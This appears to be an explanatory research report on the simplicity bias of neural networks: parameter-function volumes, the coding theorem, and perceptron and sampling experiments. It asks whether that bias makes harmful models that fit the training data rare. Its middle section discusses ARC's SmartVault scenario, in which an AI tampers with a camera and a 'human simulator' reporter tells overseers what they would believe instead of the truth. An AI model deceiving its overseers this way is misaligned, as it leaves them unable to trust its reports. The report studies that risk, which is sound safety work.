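# Does the simplicity bias of neural networks make bad models that fit the training data rare?

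## Many models fit the same data: the terms of the question

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks with random parameters to compute functions with short descriptions far more often than complicated ones. Researchers study it mainly to explain why large networks do well on data outside their training set, but it also bears on a concern in AI safety. Training tests a network only on its training examples, and many networks that fit those examples would behave differently on other inputs, some of them badly. If the bias is strong and the bad networks are the complicated ones, training may almost never produce them.

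A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, called its parameters. Small image classifiers have tens of thousands of parameters, and large language models have many billions. To train a classifier, a developer collects a training set S, a list of inputs paired with their correct answers. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random parameters. It then repeatedly measures the network's error on a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The result is a single setting of the parameters, which determines the network's answer to every possible input, including inputs nobody has checked.

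A model is consistent with the training set S if it gives the right answer on every example in S, whatever it does elsewhere. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) observe in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that however much data one has, endlessly many classifiers fit it and disagree about new cases. Modern networks have enough parameters for this to matter in practice. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that countless parameter settings bring the training error to zero, but only some of them do well on new data.

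Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. Such a function has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. If 64 of them are in the training set, the other 64 can have any combination of labels, so 2^64 functions, or about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data. Only one of these is correct on all 128 inputs. A learner that chose among them with equal probability would do no better than chance on the unseen inputs, because exactly half of them output 1 for any given unseen input. A network that does better than chance must therefore favor some of these functions over others.

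### Parameters, functions and volume

To state that preference exactly, we have to distinguish a network's parameters from the function it computes, because two networks with different parameters can give the same answer to every input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, called the rule that takes each parameter setting θ to its function f_θ the parameter-function map. SGD updates the parameters, but the network's output on a new input depends only on the function.

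Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions get far more of them than others. Saying how many more requires a way to weigh regions of parameter space. The usual choice is the distribution from which training draws its starting parameters, typically a Gaussian (a bell curve) for each one. The volume of a function f is the probability that a random draw from this distribution computes f:

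P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the density of the starting distribution, and the bracketed term equals 1 where the parameters compute f and 0 elsewhere. The integral gives the total probability, under the starting distribution, of the parameters that compute f.

Nobody can compare two networks on every possible input, so in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) define a function by the labels it gives to the training set and one fixed test set. Two networks that agree on those inputs count as the same function, even if they would disagree on other images. This definition makes the probabilities measurable, but the results don't show faults that appear only outside the chosen inputs.

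Now suppose someone draws parameters at random, checks whether they fit S, and keeps drawing until they do. Researchers call this procedure guess and check. The probability that it ends at f is the Bayesian posterior:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f is consistent with S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the total volume of all consistent functions. The procedure takes 1/P(S) draws on average, which makes it impractical for all but small problems. The formula also shows that conditioning on the data eliminates the functions that get an example wrong but does not change the relative weights of the rest. If one consistent function has a thousand times the volume of another, it is a thousand times as probable under the posterior.

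SGD does not guess and check, so a separate probability, P_SGD(f|S), is defined as the probability that SGD, started from random parameters and trained on S, ends at f. Mingard and colleagues describe it as a measure of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to f. In most of their experiments, they stopped each run after the first pass through the data at which the network got every training example right. Step size, batch size and the stopping rule can all affect P_SGD but are not part of the definition of P_B, so the two probabilities need not be equal.

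### The smallest example

A unit with one input and two parameters is enough to show all of these quantities. Its input x is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when wx + b is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The parameters w and b are independent samples from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This unit is a perceptron with one input. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) analyzed perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*.

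The sum wx + b equals b when x is 0 and w + b when x is 1, so f(0) = 1 exactly when b > 0, and f(1) = 1 exactly when w + b > 0. In the plane with axes w and b, the lines b = 0 and w + b = 0 pass through the origin and divide the plane into four wedges, one for each function the unit can compute. Because w and b are independent standard Gaussians, their joint distribution is the same in every direction from the origin, so the probability of a wedge is its angle divided by 360 degrees. The lines cross at 45 degrees, so two of the wedges are 45 degrees wide and the other two are 135 degrees wide.

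| Function | f(0) | f(1) | Condition | Angle | Volume P(f) | Posterior after the example f(0) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | b > 0, w + b > 0 | 135° | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | b < 0, w + b < 0 | 135° | 3/8 | 0 |
| Identity | 0 | 1 | b < 0, w + b > 0 | 45° | 1/8 | 0 |
| Negation | 1 | 0 | b > 0, w + b < 0 | 45° | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The constant functions are more common because b is part of both sums and pushes both answers the same way. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) gives the general rule that the correlation between the sums random weights produce on two inputs equals the cosine of the angle between those inputs. If we treat b as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, the two inputs here are (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

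Suppose the training set is the single example f(0) = 1. Two functions fit it, "always 1" and negation. Their volumes are 3/8 and 1/8, so the constant is three times as likely as negation under the posterior, whereas counting each function equally would give even odds. Since P(S) = 1/2, guess and check needs two draws on average.

The 3 to 1 ratio depends on the starting distribution. If the standard deviation of b is 3 and that of w stays at 1, the constant function's probability given the example rises from 3/4 to about 0.90. Mingard and colleagues found the same trend in perceptrons with seven inputs, where the volume of a constant function approached one half as the spread of b grew.

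SGD gives another answer. The only training example has x = 0, so the error does not depend on w and training moves only b. Half of all runs start with b > 0. These already fit the data, so they stop at once, and three quarters of them compute the constant. The other half start with b < 0. If the steps are small, b rises until it just passes 0, where f(1) depends almost entirely on the sign of w, so about half of these runs compute the constant. The constant's total probability is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8, so its odds are 5 to 3, compared with 3 to 1 under the posterior. Changing the stopping rule changes this probability, even though the volumes stay the same. If training continues after the first fit, with a standard classification loss that keeps shrinking as b grows, then b keeps rising and the constant's probability approaches 1.

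### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Neither surviving function in that example counts as "bad". The standard example where one does is a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment research organization. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many mechanisms for stopping thieves for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them.

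The system's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out one whose forecast video looks good to humans. Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The video would look fine, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

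To get that information out, ARC proposes that the developers add a reporter, a further piece of network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it with SGD on cases where humans can be confident of the answer, such as when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious on camera. They hope it will still answer correctly when humans cannot judge. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes real work of this kind, in which language models were trained to answer questions about their own activations (the numbers inside a network as it runs) and tested in settings very unlike the training.

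To show how the SmartVault plan could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of how the probabilities of some variables depend on others. The predictor's variables need not match the human ones. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a human has a single variable for the diamond's location. A truthful reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, uses the predictor's variables to locate the diamond and reports its position in human terms.

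A human simulator extracts only the actions and videos from the predictor's state, works out what a human who saw them would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a perfect fake, the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there, while the truthful reporter answers that it is gone.

Humans answer the training questions correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers to them. Both are therefore consistent models with identical training error. If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces them. Harder training questions do not automatically distinguish the two. ARC considers, among other ideas, having humans operate the vault and try to fool other humans, and giving the human labelers AI assistance. For each, it describes a more elaborate simulator that also fits the new data.

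Both reporters remain possible after conditioning on S, and their posterior odds are the ratio of their volumes. Each reporter is a family of functions (many functions would answer truthfully and differ only in trivial ways), so its volume is the sum over that family. The ratio may depend on which reporter is simpler, which the SmartVault set-up alone does not determine.

### Two standards for a training method

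ARC requires a training method to be safe for every model it could plausibly produce, however unlikely. This report calls that the worst-case requirement. Christiano and colleagues apply it as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a situation where it would yield a bad reporter. One such situation is that the predictor works like the Bayes net, and the method must not fail there, "regardless of how likely that is". Even if SGD might find the truthful reporter, ARC keeps looking for a better method as long as SGD could plausibly find the human simulator. Because the breaker's story must be plausible, the builder can win by showing that it is incoherent. Christiano's essay *My research methodology* describes the goal as a method for which nobody can come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment, and puts the chance of finding such a method at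 25 to 50 percent. ARC sets so strict a standard mainly because a method that works on present systems might fail with little warning on more capable ones.

The other standard allows bad consistent models to exist and concerns the probability that training ends at one. If B is the set of consistent functions that would behave badly, this probability is the sum of P_SGD(f|S) over all f in B, and the hope is that it is tiny. In the one-input example, suppose negation is bad. Training on f(0) = 1 alone then fails the worst-case requirement, because negation fits the data. For the probabilistic standard, the probability of learning negation is 1/4 under guess and check and 3/8 under SGD with small steps and early stopping. Adding a second training example, f(1) = 1, would satisfy both standards.

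Many learning theorists now also appeal to a preference among the models that fit the data. The field's classical guarantees, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, hold for all the models in a class at once. With enough data, every model has nearly the same error on new cases as on the training set, so it does not matter which one the algorithm picks. But for the enormous classes that modern networks can express, these guarantees no longer give a useful bound on error. For the reporter problem, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, however accurate the feedback. The theorem does not estimate how often such training would go wrong.

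Quantifying how rare bad models are requires a measure over models. P(f) is the natural candidate. Once the architecture and the starting distribution are fixed, P(f) has a definite value for every function, though that value is often too small to estimate by sampling. A different starting distribution can change the odds, as the example of the one-input unit showed.

One also needs evidence that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume in parameter space. Valle Pérez and colleagues stated the informal assumption that SGD samples the parameter settings with zero training error close to uniformly. If this holds well enough, P_B can stand in for P_SGD, and the probability of a bad outcome is the volume of B divided by the volume of all consistent functions. For safety, P_B must also match P_SGD on rare functions. An experiment with a million training runs can compare the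 two probabilities for functions that turn up many times, but it provides little evidence about a function that SGD finds once in a billion runs.

The simplicity bias alone does not determine the bad models' share, which still has to be estimated. The estimate requires a definition of which functions are bad. Pakman and colleagues make the related point that the training set alone does not determine which models generalize well, because that depends on later data. The estimate must also include the combined volume of all the bad functions. Suppose that in the seven-input problem the one correct function had a volume of 10^-3 and each of the other 2^64 or so consistent functions had a volume of only 10^-20. The correct function would be far more probable than any other single function, but the others would have a combined volume of about 0.18, so guess and check would end at one of them more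 than 99 times in 100.

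## Why most parameter settings compute simple functions: the theory

The volumes in the last example were illustrative. The theory of simplicity bias is an attempt to predict real volumes from the length of the description each function needs. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing a record of a million coin flips almost always takes a program of about a million bits. We can also treat a network's function as a string by listing its outputs for every possible input in a fixed order. A yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs becomes a string of 128 bits.

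### From random programs to random parameters

Suppose someone feeds random bits to a general-purpose computer, which reads them as a program. Each program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of a longer one, and any particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^-l. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits. The computer therefore prints x with probability at least 2^-K(x), and longer programs for x can only add to that. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that they add at most a constant factor. His result is the coding theorem:

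2^(-K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + c)

The constant c depends on the computer but not on x. Apart from that constant, an output is twice as likely as one whose shortest program is one bit longer.

A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, and its parameters are not programs in this sense. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version of the theorem for ordinary maps, such as the rule that takes an RNA sequence to its folded shape. Their argument is short. Given the map f and the size n of its inputs, a program can run through every input, count how often each output appears, and so obtain P(x) for every x. It can then give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for commoner outputs. A standard code of this kind uses about log2(1/P(x)) bits for x. An output that one input in a thousand produces, for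 instance, gets a codeword of about 10 or 11 bits. The shortest description of x, given the map, can be longer than this codeword by at most a constant. Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x|f,n) + c)

where K(x|f,n) is the length of the shortest program for x when f and n are already available.

To turn this into something usable, Dingle and colleagues impose five conditions:

- The map has a short description compared with its typical outputs, so that knowing it hardly helps to describe one of them and K(x|f,n) is close to K(x).
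- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- There are many possible outputs.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map does not mostly produce strings like the digits of π, which have a short program but look random to a compression algorithm.

The last condition matters because no general method can compute K(x). Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃(x), based on how well a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) shrinks the string. The result is the simplicity-bias bound:

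P(x) ≲ 2^(-aK̃(x) - b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the output. The value of a is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest K̃ among those outputs. The default guess for b is 0.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that the parameter-function map meets these conditions. A few lines of text specify an architecture, whereas a typical function of n binary inputs takes about 2^n bits to write down, and a great many parameter settings compute each common function. But *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) acknowledges that nobody has a full account of which maps show the bias. The first condition also needs care in the SmartVault, because the map from the reporter's parameters to its answers includes the large trained predictor and so has a very long description. The relevant complexity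 there is K(x|f,n), the length of a reporter's description given the predictor.

### What a difference in bits is worth

If two functions differ by d bits of estimated complexity, their upper bounds differ by a factor of 2^(ad), which grows exponentially with the slope a. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a ≈ 0.38 for a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The other values below a = 1 come from Dingle and colleagues.

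| Map | Slope a | Ratio of bounds for 10 bits | Ratio of bounds for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs (coding theorem) | 1 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Financial trading model | 0.60 | 64 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Seven-input neural network | 0.38 | 14 | 2.7 × 10^11 |
| RNA folding | 0.32 | 9 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| Plant-growth model | 0.13 | 2.5 | 8,192 |

These are ratios between upper bounds, and the ratios between the actual volumes can be very different. The coding theorem bounds P(x) from above and below, but the bound for ordinary maps is only an upper bound. Under that bound, complex outputs must be rare, but simple ones are not necessarily common.

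Researchers have found rare simple outputs in nearly every map they have examined. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) gives an example from economic time series, converted to strings by writing 1 where the series is above its average and 0 where it is below. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s is common, because any steadily rising series produces it. A row of 1s with a single 0 in the middle has the same estimated complexity but is about a thousand times rarer, because it needs one very low value among many high ones. A general-purpose computer cannot have this gap, because it can run the short program for any simple string, but an ordinary map may have no efficient way to produce that string. The upper bound is harder to violate, because a simple map that often produced a particular complex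 output would have to create information from nothing.

Neural networks also have simple functions with small volume. A single unit with two inputs cannot compute "exactly one input is 1" (XOR), so this function has zero volume despite its short description. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online summary of this research, considered such a unit with its two weights and threshold term drawn uniformly from a cube, and calculated a volume of 13/48 for "always 1", 2/48 for OR and 1/48 for AND. In the same discussion, Mingard agreed that the evidence supports "large volume implies simple" but not the converse, and gave the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, as a simple function with small volume.

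Alaskandarani and Dingle tested how often complexity alone picks out the more probable of two outputs. On four maps, they predicted each time that the simpler output was more probable; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Their prediction was right 78 to 82 percent of the time when random inputs generated the pairs, and 63 to 80 percent of the time when they drew the pairs evenly from the list of outputs. The 63 percent came from the map they had sampled most thoroughly. Comparing two reporters specified in advance is more like the second test, so a modest difference in complexity would be weak evidence about which has more volume.

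Rare simple outputs cannot have much combined probability, however. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* traces outputs far below the bound to unusually simple inputs, and most inputs are complex. All the outputs at least 20 bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about two in a million, up to a constant factor. Most random draws therefore produce outputs near the bound, even though most distinct outputs are well below it.

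### Unused parameters

As Mingard and colleagues note in their work on perceptrons, the bound predicts only that a biased map of the right kind will favor simple outputs. It does not explain why a map would be biased. Explaining that requires examining how parameters encode functions.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) begins with a toy language in which every program is a string of exactly C bits and the computer ignores everything after the first END. Suppose C is 100. A function with a 20-bit description, including END, leaves the other 80 bits free, so 2^80 of the 2^100 strings compute it, or about one in a million. A function that needs 40 bits leaves only 60 free, so about one string in a trillion computes it. Choosing a string uniformly at random therefore favors functions with short descriptions. This advantage disappears if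 we choose uniformly from the valid descriptions instead, each stopping at END, because every description then counts once, whatever its length.

Units that a network does not need work like the bits after END. Take a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, where each of the 1,100 weights has four possible values, one of them zero. Suppose two hidden units are enough to compute some function. A random network computes it if the 20 weights into two particular units and the 2 weights out of them have the right values, and the 98 weights out of the other units are zero. The 980 weights into those other units can then take any value. Only 120 weights are fixed, so the function's volume is at least 4^-120 = 2^-240. For a function that needs five hidden units, 150 weights are fixed and the lower bound is 2^-300, smaller by a factor of about 10^18.

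This argument supplies the lower limit that the bound of Dingle and colleagues lacks, though for a different kind of simplicity. A function that a narrow network can compute must occupy at least a certain volume of a wider network's parameter space. Buzaglo and colleagues prove versions for networks of any depth and for convolutional networks. The guarantee is stronger if each unit also has its own multiplier, because setting that one number to zero switches the unit off. Continuous weights have zero probability of being exactly zero, so the proof for them also assumes that the data stay away from the boundaries where the narrow network's units switch on or off.

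### A theorem about perceptrons

For the simplest networks, it is possible to prove a bias without any appeal to Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues consider a perceptron with n binary inputs and no threshold term (the b of the one-input unit). Let T be the number of the 2^n possible inputs on which it outputs 1. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weights' distribution unchanged, as with independent Gaussians centered on 0, then

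P(T = t) = 2^-n for every t from 0 to 2^n - 1

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. There are 2^n equally likely ways to choose the signs, and each gives a different value of T, the number of inputs with a positive weighted sum. For example, take two input bits and suppose w1 is larger in size than w2. The four possible inputs give the sums 0, w2, w1 and w1 + w2. Three of these sums are positive if both weights are positive, two if only w1 is, one if only w2 is, and none if neither is. So T takes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 with probability 1/4 each.

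The bias appears when we count the functions that share each value of T. With seven inputs, each value has probability 1/128. Only one function has T = 0, so "always 0" has the full 1/128. If we picked uniformly among all 2^128 functions of seven inputs, its probability would be 2^-128. Seven of the functions a perceptron can compute have T = 1, and they average 1/896 each. Many more have T near 64, so each of those has a much smaller probability on average. Functions that give nearly the same answer everywhere are simple in the sense that a short list of exceptions describes them.

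The theorem also shows that random perceptrons can be strongly biased toward each simple function without being biased toward simple functions as a group. A random perceptron is exactly as likely to output 1 on 64 of the 128 inputs as on none of them. Each complex function takes up less volume, but there are enough of them to make up the difference, as in the earlier example with 2^64 consistent functions.

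The number of 1s a function outputs is only part of what makes it simple. The function with the string 010101… outputs 1 on half its inputs but has a very short description. In sampling experiments, Mingard and colleagues found that this function and its equivalents were the most common ones with T = 64, which their theorem does not explain. They also proved that, in very wide networks under certain conditions on the threshold terms, adding layers of ReLU units (which replace negative values with 0) strengthens the preference for lopsided functions. With enough layers, the two constant functions take up almost all the volume. The preference also depends on how the inputs are coded. If they are coded as -1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a threshold gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so it always outputs 1 on half of them and no longer prefers lopsided functions.

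### From volume to generalization

Guess and check needs little data when the right function has a large volume. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proves this for random Boolean formulas, which are trees of AND and OR gates applied to the inputs. A function chosen uniformly at random from those that fit the data has only chance accuracy on new inputs, as in the seven-input example, but a randomly built formula that fits the data does better than chance if there are enough examples and a small enough formula computes the target. For a million black-and-white training images of 784 pixels each, a formula with on the order of 100,000 gates is small enough.

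The argument works for any way of drawing functions at random. Let p be the probability that one draw gives the target function. Guess and check stops when it draws the target, if not before, so it usually needs no more than about 1/p draws. The draws do not depend on the training data, so we can treat the procedure as choosing from a list of about 1/p functions fixed in advance. A function on the list that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs gets N random training examples right with probability at most (1 - ε)^N, which is less than e^(-εN). The probability that any such function on the list fits all N examples is therefore at most about (1/p)e^(-εN), which is small once N exceeds log(1/p)/ε by a reasonable margin.

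Buzaglo and colleagues give the exact statement. With natural logarithms, a random consistent network has error below ε with probability at least 1 - δ if

N > (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so a manageable number can be enough even when p is tiny. In the example with 100 hidden units, a target that needs only two of them has p of at least 2^-240. About 3,600 examples are then enough for an error below 5 percent with 99 percent confidence, while a standard bound that treats all 2^2200 weight settings alike requires about 30,600. If p were a thousand times smaller, the 3,600 would rise by only about 140.

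They also show that the share of the consistent volume belonging to networks with error above ε shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. With 10,000 examples in the same case, networks that are wrong at least 5 percent of the time make up less than 10^-23 of the consistent volume, unless the training set is an unlucky draw, which has a similarly small probability. An algorithm would often end at such networks only if it were strongly biased toward them.

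Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier used a related theorem to bound the average error of the functions that fit the data. That theorem replaces p with P(S), the total volume of those functions, which is at least as large as p.

How strong these guarantees are in practice depends on p, which nobody knows for realistic tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the 25 percent error of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. Their bound would account for this error if a network 5 percent as wide, with about 159,000 parameters, could label the images perfectly. They could not check whether such a small network exists, because standard training may fail to find it even if it does.

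A more basic limitation for safety is that these theorems define error as the probability of a wrong answer on an input from the same distribution as the training examples. They treat any function that agrees with the target on that distribution as the target itself. If humans judge every training question correctly, the theorems count the human simulator as the truthful reporter, and its volume adds to p, which strengthens the guarantee. The bound is also weak for faults that are rare within the distribution. Excluding a fault that appears on one in a million inputs requires an ε of 10^-6, which raises the number of examples needed from 3,600 to about 180 million.

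### Symmetry and "heat death"

Recent theory has extended the volume argument to networks whose parameters keep moving at random. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) study parameter symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the function unchanged. In the tiny network f(x) = uvx, doubling u and halving v is one such change. The settings that compute one function can therefore extend to infinity, and their total volume may be infinite. To compare such volumes, Portilheiro and colleagues make them finite by penalizing large parameters, then track their relative sizes as the penalty shrinks to zero.

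Training can be modeled as Langevin dynamics, in which the parameters move to reduce the error while random noise perturbs them. In the long run, this process spends more time on functions with low error and on functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space. The symmetry of the network uvx creates no bias. In networks that multiply two square matrices, the process favors products close to low rank, meaning matrices that shrink some directions almost to zero. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it favors hidden units that contribute little. With 11 inputs, halving one unit's contribution makes the function about 1,000 times as probable, other things being equal. This is because the incoming weights of a unit that hardly affects the output can vary a lot without changing the function much, similar to unused parameters.

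This preference can outweigh the training data. In a ReLU network with at least two hidden layers and no threshold terms, the output is zero for every input if the weights into a hidden layer after the first are all negative. Scaling up all the parameters leaves a zero output unchanged, but it makes a nonzero output grow, and eventually the error grows too. As the penalty weakens, typical parameters get larger, and a growing share of the settings with tolerable error compute the zero function. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the zero function's probability approaches 1 as the penalty goes to zero, provided the noise level is fixed and the error grows without limit when a nonzero output is scaled up. They call this neural heat death. In simulations of a small network with three hidden layers and no penalty, more and more runs ended up computing zero, and the average error rose.

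Guess and check cannot fail in this way, because it rejects the zero function if any training answer is nonzero. Langevin dynamics can end at a function with some training error if that function takes up more volume in parameter space. Its noise also differs from SGD's, so the theorem does not predict that ordinary training will end at the zero function. But the theorem does give a case where a preference for simple functions leads to a useless one. The calculation somewhat resembles singular learning theory, which also studies how volume scales near good solutions.

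### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The shortest programs for a string in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. This difference hardly matters for very long descriptions. But if the translator takes 500 bits, one function's description may be 200 bits shorter than another's in one language and longer in the other. Alaskandarani and Dingle note that no known method removes this dependence. The choice of language could therefore determine which of two reporters counts as simpler. For example, the human simulator would have a short description in a language with a built-in command for "what would a human conclude?"

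Using a compression algorithm avoids the problem that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but it changes the claim. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* called it "extremely misleading" to explain the results in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, because the measures in the experiments detect only some kinds of pattern. Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here, but replied that the bound describes the data well for several measures. This agreement makes it less likely that the relationship is an artifact of one measure, but it doesn't show how any of them would rank two reporters inside a large network.

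Dingle and colleagues measure the complexity of an output from the string alone, without using the map that produced it. This keeps the claim from being circular. If "simple" just meant "has a large volume", large-volume functions would be simple by definition, and the claim would not tell us which functions those are. With a separate measure of complexity, the prediction can fail, and they built a map for which it does. The map multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and -1s and records the signs of the results. Some outputs are far more common than others, but their frequency has no relation to their complexity. The matrix takes about 1,000 bits to describe and the output only 32, so the map violates the condition that it be simple. When they built the matrix from a single row with a simple pattern, the bias toward simple outputs appeared.

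Some neural networks may lack a bias toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues discuss networks with certain activation functions and large initial weights in which all functions appear to be about equally likely. ReLU networks with ordinary settings do show the bias, but this is a finding about those networks rather than neural networks in general. The evidence comes from measuring the complexity of the functions that random networks compute.

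The argument becomes circular again if the meaning of "simple" changes partway through. Portilheiro and colleagues interpret the functions their process prefers as simple because those functions vary slowly with the parameters. That property partly determines a function's volume, so it is not independent evidence that large-volume functions are simple in any other sense. Buzaglo and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of units a function needs, which lets them prove a theorem about volume, but a function that needs few units may not have a short description in English. To argue that training will find the truthful reporter because it is simple, we would need to measure the reporter's complexity without reference to its volume, and have evidence that the same measure predicts volume in the network that will be trained.

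## What randomly initialized networks compute

Researchers can estimate a function's volume in a small enough network by drawing parameters at random many times and counting how often the network computes that function.

### A hundred million draws

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a seven-input network with two hidden layers of 40 units. To check that it could compute nearly all of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, they picked 1,000 functions at random and trained the network on each. It fitted all 1,000 perfectly. They then drew 10^8 random parameter settings.

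Some functions came up repeatedly in this sample, although the chance of seeing even one function twice would be about 10^-23 if every function had the same volume. Their estimated volumes differed by orders of magnitude. The largest volume at a given Lempel–Ziv complexity fell exponentially as complexity rose. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted an upper bound with a slope of 0.38, which limits a function's volume to about 1 in 4,000 at an estimated complexity of 31.5, about 1 in 40 million at 66.5, and about 1 in 400 billion at 101.5.

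The sample also covers little of this range. A function with a volume of 1 in 400 billion will almost certainly not appear in 10^8 draws, and if it does, it will appear only once. Valle Pérez and colleagues left functions seen only once out of their plots, because one appearance gives almost no information about volume. Their curve therefore describes the most common functions, and extending it to complex ones is extrapolation. The pattern did hold for every architecture they tried and for several other measures of complexity, including the length of a function's shortest Boolean formula.

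They also trained the network on half of the 128 inputs, tested it on the other half, and compared it with an unbiased learner, which is equally likely to choose any function that fits the training data. When the target function was simple, the network found much simpler functions than the unbiased learner did and made fewer errors. This advantage disappeared when the target was nearly as complex as possible. This result is expected if the bias in volume caused the good performance, but the network and the unbiased learner also differ in other ways. A better test would change the strength of the bias within one kind of network.

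### Weakening the bias

Mingard and colleagues ran that test in "Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor". Their networks used units that apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that turns any sum into a number between -1 and 1. The curve is almost straight near zero and flat far from it, so the size of the weights determines which part of the curve the units use. Small initial weights put the network in the ordered regime, where the difference between two similar inputs shrinks from layer to layer and the network tends to give both the same answer. Large initial weights put it in the chaotic regime, where small differences grow and flipping one input bit can completely change the signals in the last layer.

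The network had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven binary inputs. The standard deviation of its initial weights, σw, ranged from 1 to 8. At σw = 1, the volumes resembled those of a ReLU network. As σw rose, the bias toward simple functions weakened, but it did not vanish. Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σw = 8, the simplest functions have about 10^25 times the average volume. (The average is 2^-128, so this is still only about 3 × 10^-14, far too small to measure with 10^8 draws.)

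They then trained the networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the inputs, stopping as soon as a network got all 64 right. On simple targets, networks with σw = 8 made many more errors on the remaining inputs than networks with σw = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. The strongly biased networks (σw = 1) usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased ones (σw = 8) usually learned one more complex than the target.

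An advantage of 10^25 for the simplest functions is not enough because, as with perceptrons, complex functions can make up in number what they lack in individual volume. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. Suppose each has a volume proportional to 2^(-αK). Their combined volume, which Mingard and colleagues write as P(K), is then

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(-αK) = 2^((1-α)K)

If α is 1, the two factors cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have any complexity. If α is 0.9, the functions at a given level of complexity have about 1,000 times the combined volume of the functions that are 100 bits simpler. If α is 0.5, they have about 10^15 times the volume.

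Mingard and colleagues measured P(K) in the two networks. It was nearly flat at σw = 1, while at σw = 8 it rose steeply toward complex functions. (The K in the formula is an ideal length in bits. Lempel–Ziv estimates for such short strings are on a different scale, so we cannot read the fitted slope of 0.38 as a value of α.)

With a flat P(K), the training data has enough influence to favor the right function, though P(K) alone does not favor it. A function that is wrong on half of all inputs fits 64 random examples with probability about 5 × 10^-20, while one that is wrong on 1 percent fits them about half the time. The functions with the fewest errors tend to have about the same complexity as the target, so training usually ends near that complexity when high-complexity functions do not take up far more volume.

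Mingard and colleagues checked this by discarding every trained network whose function exceeded a complexity limit. With 100 training examples, raising the limit above the target's complexity barely changed the σw = 1 network's error, while the unbiased learner's error grew steadily. In 10,000 runs, the σw = 1 network never learned a function with complexity much above 70, and the σw = 8 network never learned one with complexity much below 70.

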